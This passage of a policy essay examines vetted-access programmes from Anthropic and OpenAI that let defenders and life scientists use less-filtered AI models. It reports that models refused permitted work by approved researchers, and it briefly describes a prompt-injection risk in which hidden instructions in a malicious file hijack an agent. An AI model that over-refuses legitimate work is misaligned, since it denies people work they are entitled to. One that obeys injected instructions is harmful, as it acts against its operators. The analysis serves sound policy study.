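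Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation needs background checks on staff, control over their devices and evidence of its testing work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants who qualify only for a lower level than they requested get that level while the review continues.

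An older programme, Project Glasswing, gave organisations that maintain important software access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. By June about 200 groups had access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glasswing's members are now moving to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for current models.

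OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber, and since August it has offered two levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models for approved defenders. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says both are open to approved individuals and organisations, subject to identity checks, monitoring and legal promises about use, but it gives no target for approval times.

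Removing the filters made almost no difference to how often the model completed the most sensitive requests. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as ones about getting past a login. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Vetted users therefore also need a model that will do the work they are approved for. The results are weak evidence about the malware analysis and code review that Daybreak Blue is meant for.

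Even approved users got many refusals before then. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous model for specialists, completed only 57.3% of the same requests, and OpenAI says security researchers complained about it.

SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems under Trusted Access for Cyber. But in one example that OpenAI published, the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber helped with a tool that bypasses macOS password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which the other versions refused to write. Such a tool could steal someone's logins, so safety at this level of access depends heavily on vetting and monitoring.

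OpenAI has been more cautious with its newest model. It released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November and plans to extend it to the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's current rules give the number of people admitted. In June, CyberMaterial put the number of partners with the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber at about 30.

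These programmes have produced useful defensive work. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its announcement of a new Cyber Mission that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

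### Vetted access for biology

Biologists have had fewer options. Fable models block professional biology and drug development, so most researchers in these fields can use only Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos with fewer biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only in September, but by November Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* stated that life scientists could apply.

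Anthropic is working with the US government to develop its access program for life scientists and has announced that the first participants have joined. The announcements don't include the number of participants, the approval time or a detailed list of what stays blocked. Anthropic is also offering scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but these don't lift Fable's biology block.

A narrower approach is to exempt individual projects. Anthropic told applicants for its rare disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions. The developer can then assess a specific piece of research, and could limit the exemption to it. This might suit a small laboratory that can't meet the requirements for general access, though someone has to review each project.

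OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a programme for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended use of the models. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and other acute risks. Institutions apply through their account representative, and OpenAI does not say how long approval takes or how many members the programme has. It admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

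The harm that a single dishonest member could do helps explain this caution. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them are malicious. Vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the others, so 10 malicious and 8,910 legitimate users get in. If access is worth 10 units to each legitimate user, the total benefit is 89,100 units. The programme is clearly worthwhile if each malicious user does 1,000 units of harm, for a total of 10,000. If each does 10,000, the total harm is 100,000, which exceeds the benefit unless monitoring prevents some of it. These numbers are invented, but biology may be closer to the second case than most security work is.

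### Who is left out, and what members give up

Independent researchers can get only Anthropic's lowest level of access. A bug bounty hunter, who finds flaws in companies' software for a reward, can use it to confirm that a flaw is real but not to develop exploits, which Red Team Access allows. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work, so an honest new firm may not qualify.

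The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including the laws where it operates, the risk that someone will divert the capability and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but an honest defender can do little to reduce them.

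Glasswing's members come from more than 15 countries, and Techzine notes reports that they include NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, both large and well-known organisations. A foreign hospital or small security company may find it easier to download an open-weight model than to join Glasswing. Vetting could therefore increase substitution among the organisations it excludes, even though it reduces substitution among members.

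Selective access also gives AI companies influence over competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools. A rejected firm might lose customers to an approved rival even if its staff are just as good.

Approved users give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps their data to look for misuse and requires that people be able to review automated warnings. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. The data could include details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data on infrastructure they control, and some organisations are already exempt from retention.

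Anthropic warns members that, even after all this, its models and classifiers may continue to block permitted work.

Strict account rules exist partly because an attacker who steals an approved user's credentials gets the less restricted model without passing any vetting. Limiting the number of users offers some protection. If each account had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, an organisation with 75 accounts would have a 53% chance of losing at least one, compared with 22% for an organisation with 25. Anthropic also requires members who use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September. These measures don't stop an approved employee from misusing the model, so monitoring is still necessary.

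A developer can help some of the people it denies access to a model by giving them the model's results. Anthropic uses its strongest models to scan open-source projects for flaws free of charge, and its Claude Security service runs on Mythos 5.2. A volunteer who maintains a small program can learn about a flaw without being vetted for Mythos. This reduces undertreatment harm at little extra risk, but it only helps where the developer has thought to build a service, and it doesn't let a researcher pursue an unexpected lead.

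### Help in the middle of an attack

Two days is quick for a background check, but a wait that long could have taken up about half of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Approval is sometimes faster. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, but one person's experience in May doesn't show what a company can expect during an emergency.

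Other steps can add to the delay. On most products, an administrator has to assign the new access to staff after approval. Customers who use Claude through another cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos. Applicants can't correct a form after sending it, and anyone Anthropic rejects has to wait seven days to reapply.

Organisations should apply for access before an attack, although those with no security team are the least likely to do so. They could instead hire a firm that already has access. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists incident response among the services they can provide. The partner keeps control of the model, so the customer doesn't need its own approval. Anthropic lets approved firms offer a similar service if they get separate permission. A hired firm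 still needs time to learn the customer's systems, and a small organisation may not be able to afford one.

Developers could also offer temporary emergency access. Many hospitals let a doctor open a restricted patient record in an emergency, then check afterwards whether the access was justified. Similarly, an AI developer could confirm an organisation's identity in advance and, when a cyberattack begins, immediately let it use the model to analyse logs and malicious files for 72 hours. The developer's staff would review the sessions later. This access should exclude writing exploits, because an attacker could fake an emergency. This is only a proposal, and a developer would need to test how often people abused it.

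### A local model kept ready

Hugging Face advises preparing a local model before an attack. Doing so reduces undertreatment harm and makes the substitute safer, because staff can check where the files came from, test whether outsiders can hijack the model, and keep it away from important systems. Someone who downloads an altered model during a crisis may skip these steps.

Replacing a restricted hosted model with a local one resembles treating heroin users with methadone or buprenorphine. The resemblance is limited because the local model isn't necessarily safer than the hosted one, though it is safer than the model a desperate employee might otherwise choose.

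Cisco Talos discusses four ways to arrange this. An organisation that buys its own hardware has full control, but may wait months for the chips and needs specialised staff. Paying a company to run a model of its choice without added filters is easier, but private capacity is often scarce, and using shared servers may reintroduce the filters.

Another option is to use hosted models for most work and have software send refused requests to a smaller local model. Cisco Talos considers the main difficulty to be getting the second model to interpret requests the same way as the first. A more serious problem is that some refusals are correct. If instructions hidden in a malicious file have hijacked an AI agent, automatic rerouting could carry out the action that the hosted model refused. A person should therefore approve any rerouted request that could change a system, while requests that only involve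 reading logs could go through automatically.

Finally, organisations in the same industry could pay for a shared model and govern it together, which Cisco Talos calls its most speculative option. This might suit hospitals or water companies that couldn't run a large model alone. But members would have to agree on rules, and they would all need the same servers at once if the whole industry were attacked.

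Cisco belongs to both Glasswing and OpenAI's partner programme, but its researchers still recommend having a backup. Even a company with trusted access may not want to depend on it entirely.

### Warning existing users and targeting the worst ones

Pain patients tended to do worse after fast cuts to their opioid doses. A company that has built its defences around a particular AI model may also need time to replace it. Developers should therefore give notice before they tighten a safeguard, unless the danger is immediate.

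Anthropic did so in October. Existing members of its security programmes kept the access they had under their old terms, and Defense Access users have until 15 December to adopt stronger login security. In the June suspension, by contrast, even vetted users lost Mythos 5 without warning, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

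A rule in Anthropic's developer console could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If an organisation adds too many people to Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose that access until it removes some of them. An administrator who adds two colleagues during an investigation could cut off the entire team. Blocking only the extra users would avoid this.

The opioid evidence also favours acting against the worst sources over limiting everyone. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If those flags are accurate, the model can be less cautious with other users. But a defender's work can look much like an attacker's, so security professionals may be wrongly flagged more often than others. Developers should tell users when they have been flagged and let them contest it, except where a warning would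 help someone who is clearly malicious.

Developers could also pursue the illegal resellers that Britain's cyber agency linked to the recent rise in attacks. Closing a reseller's accounts cuts off many attackers at once and hardly affects ordinary customers. Some attackers would move to open-weight models, as some customers of closed pill mills moved to heroin, so investigators should track where the attackers go.

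### What developers would have to publish

Published figures on blocks rarely show who lost what. These would be more useful:

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Blocks per session, by field and type of user | Which users the safeguards affect most |
| Share of sampled blocks that outside experts consider harmless, including blocks in the safety margin | How many legitimate requests go unanswered |
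| What users did after a block | Whether they lost a minute or gave up the task |
| Applications, rejections and waiting times, by country and size of organisation | Whom vetting excludes or delays |
| Refusals of permitted work by approved users | Whether approval solves the problem |
| Confirmed misuse of approved accounts | How often vetting or account security fails |

Reported waiting times should include the slowest cases, because a programme might approve most applicants in two days and still leave one in ten waiting for a month.

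Switching is harder to measure because developers can't see where customers go. To help measure it, a developer could release a more precise classifier to a random half of users a month before the rest. If users who still have the old classifier adopt more open-weight models, its additional blocks are the likely cause. The test would add little risk because the developer was going to release the new classifier anyway.

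To learn which other models people used, the developer could survey both groups or work with a service that sells access to many companies' models. Suppose 20% of the users with the old classifier tried an open-weight model and 15% of the others did. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 8.3. With 10,000 in each, the interval would narrow to about 3.9 to 6.1.

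Large customers could collect some of this evidence themselves, starting by counting refusals, as Cisco Talos recommends. A team that also runs a local model could record which refused requests it sent to that model, how good the answers were and how much time it lost. Industry groups could combine these records without revealing individual requests. The data would cover organisations with the resources to run a second model, but not the individuals and small firms that vetting is most likely to leave out.
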